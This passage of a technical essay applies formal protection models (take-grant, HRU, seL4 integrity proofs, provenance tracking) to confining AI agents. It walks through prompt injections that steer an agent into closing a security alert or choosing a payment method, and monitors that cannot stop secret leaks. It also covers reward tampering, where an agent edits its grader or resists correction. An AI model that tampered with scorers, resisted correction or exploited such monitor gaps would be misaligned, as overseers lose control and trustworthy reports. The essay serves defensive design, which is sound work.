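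The proof turns any such machine into a protection system:

1. Each tape cell that the head has visited becomes a subject. Each subject has the right "own" over the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. Each symbol becomes a right. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has the right X over itself.
3. Each state also becomes a right. If the machine is in state q, the subject under the head has the right q over itself.
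4. Each rule becomes a command. Suppose that in state q, reading X, the machine writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command checks that subject s owns s′ and that s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It then deletes q and X from s′, enters Y there, and enters p into the cell of s.
5. A separate command creates a new subject whenever the head moves past the last cell visited so far.

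At most one command can apply at any time, so the protection system simulates the Turing machine move by move. The right that represents the final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety would therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do.

Writing a separate algorithm for each protection system doesn't help. Some Turing machines can imitate all others, and no algorithm can decide safety for all starting configurations of a protection system built from one of these. Real computers have limited memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. But even without commands that create subjects or objects, the problem is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that solving it takes exponential time.

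The theorem leaves open whether someone can prove a particular system safe, or find an algorithm for a useful class of systems. Harrison and colleagues found one for systems in which every command performs a single primitive operation. In such systems, the shortest sequence that leads to a leak has at most

g(|S₀| + 1)(|O₀| + 1) + 1

steps, where g is the number of different rights, and |S₀| and |O₀| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. An algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. The coding agent example in the previous section had three subjects, eight objects (counting the subjects) and two rights, so the limit would be 73 steps.

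This class leaves out almost all real systems. Even ordinary file creation doesn't fit, because creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two operations. Other restrictions have helped little. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo on systems that never delete or destroy anything. Safety is decidable for these systems if each command checks only one right, but not if commands may check two.

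### Two errors in the original paper

Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, reported two errors, one of which several textbooks had copied. Neither overturns the main theorem, but both matter to anyone who applies the model to an agent's settings.

The first error is the assumption, in the proof about single-operation commands, that deleting a right can never help cause a leak. Suppose a subject already has the right r over itself, and one command deletes that right and another enters it again. Under the original definition, entering it again is a leak, and no leak is possible without the deletion. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, with slightly longer limits in some cases.

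The second error concerns questions about a particular object. Harrison and colleagues proposed marking the object with a special right and then running the general test. Tripunitara and Li found five flaws in this method. One is that if a program destroys a configuration file and recreates it under the same name, the new file doesn't have the mark, so the test can wrongly report that the file is safe. Software often replaces settings files this way, so an administrator could easily make the same mistake with an agent's settings.

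Tripunitara and Li also proposed a better definition, which they call simple safety. A system is unsafe for (s, o, r) if it can reach a state in which s has r over o, although s did not have that right at the start. An administrator would ask whether an agent could gain a right in this way. Several earlier papers had stated that simple safety was undecidable, but Tripunitara and Li knew of no proof and supplied one.

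Simple safety does not cover a right that a single command both enters and deletes, because each command counts as one indivisible step. Suppose a runtime briefly gives an agent write permission, then withdraws it. An administrator who models this as one command would miss the danger, and would need to model the grant and the withdrawal as separate commands to detect it.

### Predicting behaviour and limiting rights

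*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result about what agents will do. No algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will request a dangerous program when given a particular input. The proof constructs agents that make such a request exactly when some other program halts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, also compares predicting an agent's actions to the halting problem. It concludes that nobody can quantify the risk in advance and that static access control fails badly.

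The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a runtime can block every write to the settings file without predicting whether the agent will attempt one. The difficulty Harrison and colleagues found is about how rights spread, and designers can avoid it by choosing simpler rules.

### The take-grant model

Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, took this approach in the same year. They observed that protection mechanisms may look simple but can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments tend to miss. Their take-grant model has one fixed set of rules and represents a system as a graph. Each node is a subject or an object, and an arrow from x to y is labeled with the rights x has over y. The two special rights are t ("take") and g ("grant").

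Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules, in which x must be a subject:

- Take: if x has t over y, and y has some right over z, then x can acquire that right over z.
- Grant: if x has g over y, and x has some right over z, then x can give y that right over z.
- Create: x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: x can give up any of its rights over another node.

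Suppose that every node is a subject. Then p can gain a right α over q if and only if two conditions hold in the starting graph G₀:

1. Some node s has α over q.
2. A path of arrows labelled t or g connects p to s, whichever way the arrows point.

Rights can pass in either direction along an arrow if the nodes at both ends cooperate. If x has g over y, x can pass rights to y directly. For y to pass a right back, x first creates a new node with t and g over it, and grants y the right g over this node. Then y grants its own right to the new node, and x takes it from there.

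Objects are passive and can't apply rules, so graphs that contain them need stricter conditions. Snyder uses the term "island" for a group of subjects connected by t or g arrows. Rights can cross between islands only over "bridges", which are paths of arrows that run through objects in certain patterns.

None of the rules can connect two parts of the graph unless a path of t or g arrows already connects them. An algorithm can therefore search the starting graph once, in time proportional to the number of nodes and arrows, instead of trying out sequences of commands. The result holds however many nodes programs later create. The Turing machine proof doesn't apply because it needs commands tailored to each machine, and the take-grant rules are fixed.

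### An administrator's check

Suppose an administrator wants to know whether a coding agent could ever gain permission to write to its settings file. The graph has four nodes:

**Agent —g→ Test runner ←g— Settings manager —w→ Settings file**

The agent can grant the test runner access to the code under test. The settings manager, a program that maintains the configuration, can grant the runner access to the files the tests need. Only the manager has w, the right to write to the settings file. Nothing has any rights over the agent, so the graph may look safe.

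The two conditions show that it isn't. The manager has w over the settings file, and a path of g arrows connects the agent to the manager through the runner. The manager could grant w to the runner, and the runner could pass it to the agent through a new node, as described above.

The administrator can fix this by removing the manager's g right over the runner, provided the manager hasn't already passed on w. The agent and the runner are still connected, but the manager, the only node with w over the settings file, is now separate from them. The answer becomes no and stays no, whatever the agent and the runner do. The manager can still supply test configuration by writing it to a file that the runner reads, because reading and writing don't pass on rights in this model.

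The check assumes that every program cooperates, which may seem too pessimistic. Snyder also analysed theft, in which nobody who has the right at the start grants it to anyone. In the original graph, theft is impossible because no program has t over the manager. The agent can gain w only if the manager grants it, perhaps because the manager is a confused deputy. If the runner had t over the manager instead, it could take w without the manager doing anything. The basic check gives the same answer for both graphs, but the second is more dangerous.

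Snyder also worked out the smallest number of subjects that must take part. In the original graph, the agent, the runner and the manager must all act. But the runner executes code that the agent wrote, so in practice one mistake by the manager would be enough.

Removing the arrow does not stop the agent from influencing the manager. If the agent can write to a file that the manager reads, information can pass between them without any change in rights. Bishop uses separate rules for such flows. An administrator can use them to find the paths, but not to predict what the manager will do with the information. The doctoral thesis *Practical Take-Grant Systems* used an extended version of the model to examine an existing computer system and derive ways to fix the system's weaknesses, so checks of this kind can work on real systems.

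### A machine-checked proof for seL4's rules

Bishop calls an abstract model "safe" if the right can't spread in it, and a real system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model. Researchers have come closest to proving both safety and correct implementation for seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating system core). Programs on seL4 need capabilities to use memory, communicate or control other programs, and the kernel stores these capabilities where programs can't alter them directly.

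*Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone) analyses a variant of take-grant that matches the kernel's design. The variant has no take rule, so rights spread only when a program that holds them passes them on. A program needs a capability for unused memory to create anything new. The researchers wrote their proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step.

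Their first theorem is about whether one entity, such as a program, can ever pass capabilities to another. Write s ⊢ x → y if, in state s, x has a capability with the Grant right over y. Write x ↔* y if a chain of such links connects them, in either direction. The symbol ◇ means "after some sequence of operations". Then, for entities x and y that exist in s,

¬(s ⊢ x ↔* y) ⟹ ¬◇(s ⊢ x → y).

If no chain of Grant links connects two entities now, neither will ever be able to pass capabilities to the other. Checking for such a chain may raise a false alarm in some very simple systems, but it never misses a possible leak.

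The second theorem limits what a whole group can gain. Take all the entities that Grant links connect to the agent, including any that they create later. Let A(s, e) be the rights that this group has over a resource e in state s. For any set of rights R and any state s′ that the system can reach from s,

A(s, e) ⊆ R ⟹ A(s′, e) ⊆ R.

For example, if the group starts with only read access to a monitor's log, no member will ever have a capability to write to it.

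Both theorems assume that every capability in the starting state refers to something that exists, and that nothing has capabilities before it exists. The kernel's operations preserve these conditions. The second theorem also assumes that the resource already exists, so an administrator would have to apply the theorem again to a log that the monitor creates later. The proofs don't cover physical attacks on the hardware or signals hidden in the timing of a program's work.

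Elkaduwe and colleagues also showed how to start a system that meets the conditions. A resource manager begins with all the rights, creates the separate groups and gives each its capabilities. The two groups count as one group while the manager has Grant rights over both, so it removes its own capabilities to them and exits, much as the administrator above removed an arrow. At this stage, the researchers had proved the theorems for a model of seL4's rules but had only sketched how to connect that model to the code.

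### Integrity and authority confinement

In 2011, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two related theorems that apply to the kernel's C code. They start with a policy p, which divides the system into components and lists the rights that each may have over the others. One component is the subject, meaning the one that is currently acting. Write refined(p, s) if the policy covers every right present in state s and also meets some conditions described below. If the subject calls the kernel and the state changes from s to s′, then

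refined(p, s) ⟹ integrity(p, s, s′)

refined(p, s) ⟹ refined(p, s′).

The first theorem, integrity, means that the call changes only what the policy allows the subject to change. The second, authority confinement, means that the rights present after the call are still within the policy. Both theorems require this condition before a call, so they also apply to each later call for as long as that subject acts.

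The theorems assume that the kernel's internal data are in order, which earlier proofs had established, and that the running program belongs to the subject. The policy must also meet four conditions:

- The subject has full control of itself.
- The subject doesn't have full control of any other component.
- If one component can send capabilities to another, each has full control of the other.
- The subject may send any message that a hardware interrupt could deliver while it is running.

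Together, the second and third conditions rule out any channel that carries capabilities between the subject and another component. The proof took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines. It uncovered no behaviour that broke integrity. An earlier proof had found a few access control violations in seL4's specification, which the developers fixed.

The researchers' main example was a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks and must not let information pass between them. A full copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code, handles the traffic. Nobody has to verify Linux, because the theorems limit what it can change whatever it does. But the small router manager that sets up the connections has access to both networks and doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, so someone has to verify its behaviour separately.

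Brecknell (2022), in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems*, explains that if no component controls another, one check of the starting state covers every component permanently, provided the program that loads the system is trustworthy. If a trusted component can redistribute resources, however, someone must prove that it leaves a suitable policy in place each time. Brecknell also lists proofs of confidentiality, which Sewell and colleagues had left for later. Confidentiality limits what programs can read, but integrity matters more for protecting overseers from tampering.

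### What carries over to agents

The agent can take the place of Linux in this example. The theorems don't depend on what a program is trying to do, so they would hold even if a prompt injection completely controlled the model. A designer could put the agent and its tools in one component, and the settings, monitor and log in others. If the policy gave the agent no write access to those other components and met the conditions, the agent could never gain such access through the kernel.

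The runtime is harder to fit in. Like the router manager, it may have rights that the agent lacks, and it can't exit after set-up because it has to carry out the agent's requests. If it can write to the settings file, the kernel will allow it to do so on the agent's behalf. The best solution is probably to split it into a small program that sets everything up and exits, and a second program that handles requests and has no rights over the overseers.

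Designers can also seek similar guarantees in the runtime. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires each agent in a chain to pass on only a subset of its own rights, Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ. Software can then check in advance that no agent will act with a right that someone earlier in the chain lacked.

The paper says that this rule prevents the classic confused deputy problem, and the rule does stop an employee without access to salary records from getting them through an agent. It doesn't help when a web page contains an injected instruction, because the user at the head of the chain has the right that the agent misuses.

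The seL4 theorems also cover only rights that the kernel controls. If an agent's settings are on a company's server, the kernel controls only the network connection to that server. An agent that has an administrator's token for the server can change its own limits there without contradicting either theorem.

The theorems also don't protect against an overseer who makes a bad decision. The testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study had the right to approve them, and the kernel would have carried out their decisions. An approval can also change the rules for later requests. According to *When Answering Is Administering* (2026), anyone with the right to answer a coding agent's prompts implicitly has the right to change its policy. A safety analysis that treats the policy as fixed would miss these changes.

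Finally, the policy may be wrong from the start. Authority confinement keeps a system within whatever policy its designers wrote, including one that lets the agent write to its own settings file. Under such a policy, the agent could remove its own limits and both theorems would still hold.

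## Attacks that capabilities alone do not stop

The seL4 theorems limit the rights an agent can gain, but not what it does with the rights it has. For example, an agent that sorts security alerts needs the right to close them, and something it reads may lead it to close the wrong one. Hardy recommended capabilities to stop a deputy from misusing its own rights. They work in the compiler's case, but Rajani and colleagues proved in 2016 that capabilities don't work in every case.

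### One small language, two sets of rules

The proof uses a small programming language called the region calculus. Its memory consists of references that each hold one value, which can be a number, true or false, or a capability. The capability R(r) is the right to read reference r, and W(r) is the right to write to it. Each reference r has an owner, O(r). Owners are called principals, and they are ordered by trust in a lattice, from the least trusted, ⊥, to the most trusted, ⊤. Some principals in between may not be comparable.

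A program is a series of commands, each running in a region with the authority of one principal. A region ρ may write to r only if ρ ≥ O(r). Any code with the read capability may read without restriction.

Rajani and colleagues enforce this policy in two ways. Under the access-control rules, the language checks the policy when a command writes to a reference. Under the capability rules, it checks every value a command computes and stops the program if the value is a write capability that the region may not use. Code therefore never holds a write capability it has no right to use, which is the first of the seven properties compared earlier.

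In most object-capability systems, receiving a reference entitles the recipient to it. There is no separate policy, so a bug that leaks a reference breaks no rule. Rajani and colleagues added an explicit policy so that such a leak would count as a violation. They modelled this on a part of the Firefox browser that filters references passing between websites. They offer their rules as an ideal model, and checking every value would be slow in practice.

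Their first theorem is that the access-control rules allow every step that the capability rules allow. The converse is false, as this program demonstrates:

ρ{ W(r₁) := W(r₂) }

Suppose a program stores a capability for r₂ in r₁, and ρ may write to r₁ but not to r₂. The access-control rules let the program finish because it writes only to r₁. The capability rules stop it because ρ may not even hold W(r₂). Access control is therefore strictly more permissive than the capability model.

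Under both sets of rules, a region can change a reference only if the policy lets it write there. Hardy's compiler had permission to write to the billing records it overwrote, so preventing such attacks requires another property.

### What counts as an attack

To define that property, Rajani and colleagues leave a gap in the program for the adversary's commands, which run with the adversary's own authority. They also fix a set of references that the adversary wants to change. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, whenever it finishes, each of these references meets at least one of two conditions:

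- No adversary control: the reference would have ended with the same value whatever commands the adversary had supplied.
- Direct adversary write: the adversary could have put that final value there alone, with no help from the deputy.

This test is too strict for some honest programs. A compiler may properly charge a customer more for compiling a longer program, so the customer influences a billing file that only the compiler may write to. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer mark a region of the program as endorsed to show that the deputy is meant to act on someone else's behalf there. The test then applies only to stretches of the program that contain no endorsed region.

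The definition resembles an older one, information-flow integrity, which requires protected memory to end up the same whatever the adversary does and whatever unprotected memory contained at the start. Every program with this property is free from confused-deputy attacks, but so are some programs without it. For example, a program might copy an unprotected reference into a protected one, with no point at which an adversary can act. This violates information-flow integrity because a different starting value would give a different result, but the program can't suffer a confused-deputy attack without an adversary.

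This difference matters for agents because injected text may sit in a document for months before an agent reads it. An analyst who treated the document as part of the starting memory would miss the attack, so the analyst has to count writing the document as a move by the adversary.

### Attacks that use the deputy's own capabilities

In the compiler attack, the adversary tells the deputy where to write, which Rajani and colleagues call explicit designation. The capability rules prevent this because the customer's code cannot compute a write capability for the billing file.

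In the next program, • marks the gap for the adversary and ! means "the value stored in":

⊥{ • } ∘ ⊤{ W(r) := !R(r′) }

The adversary may write to r′ but not to r, and the deputy copies r′ into r. Whatever value the adversary writes to r′, such as 41 or 42, therefore ends up in r. This is a confused-deputy attack because the adversary determines the value of r without permission to write to it, even though nobody held a capability improperly. Rajani and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, with the web server as the deputy.

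An adversary can also steer a deputy without supplying the value that it writes:

⊥{ • } ∘ ⊤{ if !R(a) then W(h) := 41 else W(h) := 42 }

Here the adversary controls only a true-or-false value in a. The deputy chose both numbers and is authorized to write to h, but the adversary decides which number the deputy writes.

In another example, the adversary supplies a value, and the deputy writes it through whatever capability it finds at a certain place in memory. That place has contained a capability for a protected reference since the start. The capability rules don't stop this attack or the others. In all three programs the deputy already has the capability it misuses, which Rajani and colleagues call implicit designation.

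### When capabilities are enough

Capabilities prevent every confused-deputy attack under two restrictions. Neither the trusted deputy's code outside endorsed regions nor the starting memory may contain a write capability for any protected reference that the adversary wants to change. The adversary can't supply such a capability, so the deputy never gets one and never writes to those references.

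Rajani and colleagues say that these restrictions "render the language useless for almost all practical purposes". For example, a program that manages an agent's settings must be able to write to the settings file, but under these restrictions it could do so only in endorsed code that the guarantee doesn't cover.

The capability rules also stop some harmless programs. Suppose a deputy always writes the number 1 to a protected reference. The adversary can't influence what is written, but if the adversary's code merely computes a forbidden capability, the rules halt the whole program.

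### Tracking where values came from

The alternative is to record where each value came from. Rajani and colleagues start from the access-control rules and label every value with a principal no more trusted than any of the value's sources. A constant in the program has the label ⊤. When code reads a reference, the result's label is the greatest lower bound of the labels involved, so mixing trusted and untrusted data gives an untrusted result.

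Explicit provenance tracking uses these labels whenever code outside an endorsed region writes to a reference r. If ℓᵣ is the label on the capability, ℓᵥ is the label on the value and ⊓ means "greatest lower bound", the write must satisfy

ℓᵣ ⊓ ℓᵥ ≥ O(r).

This stops the copying attack, because the value came from a reference that the adversary can write to. It doesn't stop the attack on the branch, because 41 and 42 are constants in the deputy's own code. The general guarantee is only slightly better than the one for capabilities. It still requires that deputies' code contain no capabilities for the references at stake, but unprotected memory may now contain them.

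Full provenance tracking adds a label for the program's current position, pc. When the program enters a branch or a loop, pc drops to reflect the sources of the condition, and it returns to its earlier value afterwards. A write must then satisfy

ℓᵣ ⊓ ℓᵥ ⊓ pc ≥ O(r).

In the branch example, pc drops to ⊥ because the condition came from the adversary, and the rule stops both writes. Rajani and colleagues proved that full tracking prevents all confused-deputy attacks outside endorsed regions, with no restriction on programs or memory. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, notes that "unconditionally" in this theorem means for every program in the region calculus, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to other systems.

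| What the adversary controls | Access control | Capabilities | Explicit provenance | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reference the deputy writes to | succeeds | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| A value that the deputy copies | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |
| A condition that selects a branch | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | stopped |
| A value written through a capability already in memory | succeeds | succeeds | stopped | stopped |

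Full tracking is much slower than explicit tracking, and both block some harmless programs. Explicit tracking blocks any unendorsed copy from a less trusted reference to a more trusted one, even if no adversary is involved. Full tracking also blocks writes that depend on a less trusted condition.

The definition covers only runs that finish, so making a deputy halt does not count as an attack. For an overseer, halting could be just as bad, because a monitor that stopped whenever it received untrusted data would be easy to switch off. A real runtime should refuse the single write, raise an alarm and keep running.

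The rules also assume a runtime that controls everyone's code, including the adversary's. Agents often call tools on other companies' machines, where the runtime can't control the code. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Confusion Security*, designed checks that only honest programs need to perform. In their example, an exchange service collects money by calling a payment function that the customer supplies. An attacker supplies the exchange's own payment function, so the exchange pays out money instead. To prevent this, the exchange marks any call to a customer-supplied function as coming from an untrusted context, and its own payment function accepts only trusted calls. A tool that changes an agent's settings could refuse calls in the same way, if the runtime could tell which calls untrusted text had influenced.

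### A dispute over the term

Capability specialists tend to define the confused deputy more narrowly. *Confused deputy* (Karp, 2026) defines it as a program that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". In the earlier *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), Karp said that failing to check the content of inputs is a different problem. Under this definition, the copying and branch examples aren't confused-deputy attacks, and capabilities look much more successful.

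Even so, the specialists don't consider capabilities a complete solution. When Karp asked whether anyone had proved that capability systems rule out confused deputies, William Leslie replied that a deputy can keep its capabilities in a list and let the client choose one. Mark Miller answered that a deputy is safe if it refers to resources only through capabilities, but called this "such a severe restriction" that many normal deputies won't meet it. He added that most of them are probably safe anyway.

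Miller's rule of thumb is to look for rights amplification, in which a program combines two references to gain a right that neither gives alone. For example, one program may hold a sealed box containing a capability while another holds the tool that opens it. In a discussion that Karp started in 2019, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, Christopher Lemmer Webber warned against deputies that try every opening tool they have until one works. Miller agreed that this makes confused deputies possible, but thought one was unlikely to arise by accident.

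Capabilities don't stop the copying and branch attacks, which are the attacks agents face most. What these attacks are called doesn't matter much for an agent's security.

### Agents choosing among their own rights

An agent closely resembles Leslie's deputy with a list. Even when the runtime keeps the tokens, the model chooses among their labels, and anything in its input can influence that choice. Surapani and colleagues note that an adversary's request to an agent arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas an operating system receives an explicit call.

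The agent that sorts security alerts fits the branch example almost exactly. Suppose it reads the log of the program that caused an alert, then either closes the alert or leaves it open for a person. The program can write to its own log but can't change the alert. If the program writes that the activity was routine maintenance and the agent accepts this, the agent closes the alert and no person reviews it. The agent had permission to close the alert, and nothing checked who wrote the text it relied on.

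In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) acknowledge this limit in CapScope, the system that gives each agent its own capabilities under a ceiling for the whole task. An injection can still make an agent misuse any right that CapScope deliberately gave that agent. In their tests, the attacker's action happened in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope. They attribute such failures to grants that were wider than the subtask needed, and to injected text that influenced how the main agent described a subtask, so that a helper received a capability the attacker wanted. In the second case, the attacker influenced which rights were granted as well as how they were used, but only within the ceiling.

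The same limit applies to secrets. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that checks who is acting, for what purpose, with what kind of data and where the data is going, but not the content itself. The paper proves that if the agent may post somewhere outsiders can see, this monitor can't prevent it from posting a secret there. A harmless message and a secret one can match on everything the monitor checks, so a monitor that allows the first must also allow the second.

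Tran-Truong and colleagues also tried 26 attacks on their own capability system. Three leaked a secret, all through public code-review comments that the agent was allowed to write. A filter that blocked any message containing the secret stopped all the leaks, but it also blocked four of five legitimate messages. They recommend combining capabilities with content checks. This seems right, although content checks seem hard to do well, given how many legitimate messages the filter blocked.

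### A definition for agents

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines a confused deputy as an agent that uses its own access to serve a user who lacks that access, as when the employee obtained everyone's salaries. This definition is narrower than Rajani and colleagues' because the adversary must be the logged-in user who started the task. In the region calculus, the adversary is the source of the commands that fill the gap, which could be a web page's author or the program that wrote the log. The *Framework* classifies an outsider's text as indirect prompt injection, and counts it as an attack only if the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

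That condition allows some steering. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. The paper calls this a violation because only the user should choose how to pay. But its general formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task. Paying for the ingredients serves the task, so the formula allows the recipe's instruction. Full provenance tracking would block the recipe's choice if the payment were a protected reference.

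In other respects the *Framework*'s definition is broader. It covers reading, which the region calculus does not restrict, so the salary case would not count as an attack under Rajani and colleagues' definition. The *Framework*'s definition also makes no exception for endorsed actions. Suppose an employee asks the agent how many days of leave they have left, and the agent looks this up in the personnel database. Taken literally, the definition makes this a confused-deputy attack, even though the company installed the agent to do such lookups. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) adds the condition that the deputy must act because of the user's request. This excludes coincidences but does not distinguish the salary case from the leave request.

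### Provenance inside a language model

Full provenance tracking would cover the alert and the recipe, but it is hard to apply to a language model. In the region calculus, every copy and branch is visible in the code. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that trackers that follow exact memory locations and program branches miss cases where a model rewrites or summarizes untrusted text, or uses it to choose a later action. The *Framework* describes identifying which inputs caused an action as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

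The safe assumption is that everything in a model's input influences everything it writes afterward. Under this assumption, once an agent has read one untrusted page, all its later requests would have the lowest label, and the runtime would refuse every write to a protected resource. This would prevent the attacks, but it would also keep the agent from doing most of its work.

Gallo arrives at much the same place from a rule about rights. If several events jointly cause an action, the action may use only the rights that all of them carry:

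C(e) ⊆ C(p₁) ∩ C(p₂) ∩ …

Limiting an action to the rights shared by all its causes covers injected text, because the web page counts as a cause, whereas letting each agent in a chain pass on only a subset of its own rights does not. But the page's author usually has no rights over the user's files, so the intersection is empty and the agent can do nothing with them. Any task that usefully combines the page and the files needs an explicit exception.

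Designers can avoid part of the problem by making the important choices before the model reads anything untrusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists systems that separate the agent's plan from the data it handles or track labels while the agent runs. The section on controlled tests covers how well these defences work.

In some tasks, untrusted data has to influence a protected decision, as with the compiler's bill, and the developer must endorse that decision. The theorem gives no protection inside an endorsed region. One form of endorsement is to ask a person to approve the action, but this is weak if people approve nearly everything. A small program that reduces the untrusted text to a number or a yes-or-no answer is better, though the branch example shows that one true-or-false value can be enough to steer a deputy. Developers should therefore endorse a choice only if they could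 accept every option the adversary might select. For example, the agent that sorts alerts could move an alert to a slower queue that a person still reads, and leave closing it to that person.

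## Keeping reward and scoring systems out of the agent's reach

A score has to depend on the agent's work to be useful, so a designer can't protect the score by blocking all of the agent's influence on it, as one might for a settings file.

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, scores behaviour with a number called the reward and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If an agent can get a higher reward by changing the reward calculation than by doing the task, training will encourage it to change the calculation.

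*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent gains from tampering with its reward and how designers could remove that gain. It distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, the number the agent receives. Tampering weakens the connection between the two.

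### Two ways to tamper with a reward

A reward function is usually a program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent can tamper with the function by changing the program, its output or the human feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stops driving. The reward function still works, but it receives a false position. A coding agent would tamper with the function by editing the grading program, and with the inputs by replacing the test report the program reads.

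Everitt and colleagues represent these situations with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. A simplified version for one action looks like this:

```
Action A₁ ────→ State S₂ ────→ Reward R₂
    │                              ↑
    └────→ Reward function Θ₂ ─────┘
```

S₂ is the state of the world after the action and Θ₂ is the reward function at that point, so the reward is R₂ = R(S₂; Θ₂). The designer wants the agent to raise the reward along the upper path, by improving the state of the world. Along the lower path, the agent tampers with the reward function instead. To show tampering with inputs, the diagram would need an observation between the state and the reward, and an arrow from the action to whatever determines the observation's accuracy.

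An agent has an incentive to cause an event as a means to reward if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. On the diagram, this requires a path from the action through the event to the reward. A path makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward has no reason to tamper with that function, even if such a path exists.

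The paper's running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent switch the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. A standard agent that plans perfectly sets both values to +1 and collects everything.

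### Removing the incentive

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its present reward function. At time k, a standard agent chooses actions to maximize

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where m is the last time step. The changed agent maximizes

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The later functions no longer appear in the sum, so rewriting them does not directly raise the total. The agent can't change Θₖ either, because it was already in place before the agent chose its action.

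But a later function will still guide the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its present function, because it would otherwise work towards something else later. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. It doesn't tamper with the function, but it resists correction, which may be worse.

Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version of the agent, which plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions, even though those actions will follow whatever function is in force at the time. This agent has no reason to protect the function or to change it, so in the grid it accepts the user's correction and collects diamonds.

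This result depends on two assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward at any time must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which function is in force by then. The version that plans for later changes also assumes that the function reveals nothing about how the world will behave. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to learn from the user's reaction. Privacy could easily fail in a company's systems. If a release system reads the same scoring file to decide which programs to ship, an agent that wants a program shipped has a reason to edit the file.

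Another approach, direct learning, lets the agent plan for corrections without gaining from steering them. The agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Forging a correction would not change the intended function, so the agent has no reason to forge one. In the grid, it goes straight to the user to find out what to collect. The designer has to specify how the user's corrections relate to the intended function, including corrections that the agent has corrupted. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

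A counterfactual agent avoids this difficulty by pursuing the reward function that the user would have settled on if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy could be going to the user and staying there. The agent needs to predict accurately what the user would have done, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both designs also give the agent a reason to seek information, perhaps by questioning the user more forcefully than they would like.

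Tampering with the reward function's inputs needs different remedies. A reward function that sees the full history of actions and observations could reward only a course of action known to accomplish the task, but a designer who knew that course could program the agent to follow it. A more practical proposal bases reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. If an agent tasked with bringing diamonds to a goal area tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera, it still believes the area is empty, so it gains no reward. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations reveal whether it has done the task.

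Everitt and colleagues show that several of these designs can work together and that, under their assumptions, the protection holds no matter how capable the agent becomes. They studied agents that learn while deployed and left the details of other forms of training to later work. The designs also don't correct a reward function that rewards the wrong thing.

For a language model, the nearest practical equivalent of judging plans by the present function is probably to score each run with a copy of the scorer saved before the run began. Editing the scorer during the run would then not affect the score. This design still depends on access control, because the agent must be unable to reach the saved copy.

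### Removing the ability

Access control removes the arrow from the agent's action to the reward function, so it doesn't matter whether the agent would gain from a change. For a coding task, a designer could divide the rights among four programs:

| | Agent's workspace | Copy of the work | Expected answers | Scoring program | Stored score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read, write | none | none | none | none |
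| Copier | read | write | none | none | none |
| Runner | none | read | none | none | none |
| Scorer | none | none | read | read | write |

When the agent finishes, the copier makes a copy of its work that the agent can't change. The runner executes the copied code in a sandbox. The scorer sends the runner one test input at a time, compares each output with the expected answer and records the score. Only the developers can change the scoring program. The scorer and its files should be on a separate machine or under a separate account, and the agent should have no token that works there. The agent can still run practice tests in its workspace, but the scorer never reads their results.

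Because the submitted code acts with the runner's rights, the runner has no access to the expected answers or the score.

The agent has no permission to write the score, but it still has authority over the score through its work. In the region calculus, scoring is an endorsed step, so the guarantee against confused deputies doesn't apply to it. The scorer should therefore measure results itself. If it relied on the submitted code to report whether the tests had passed, the code could falsely report success, and the permissions in the table would not prevent this.

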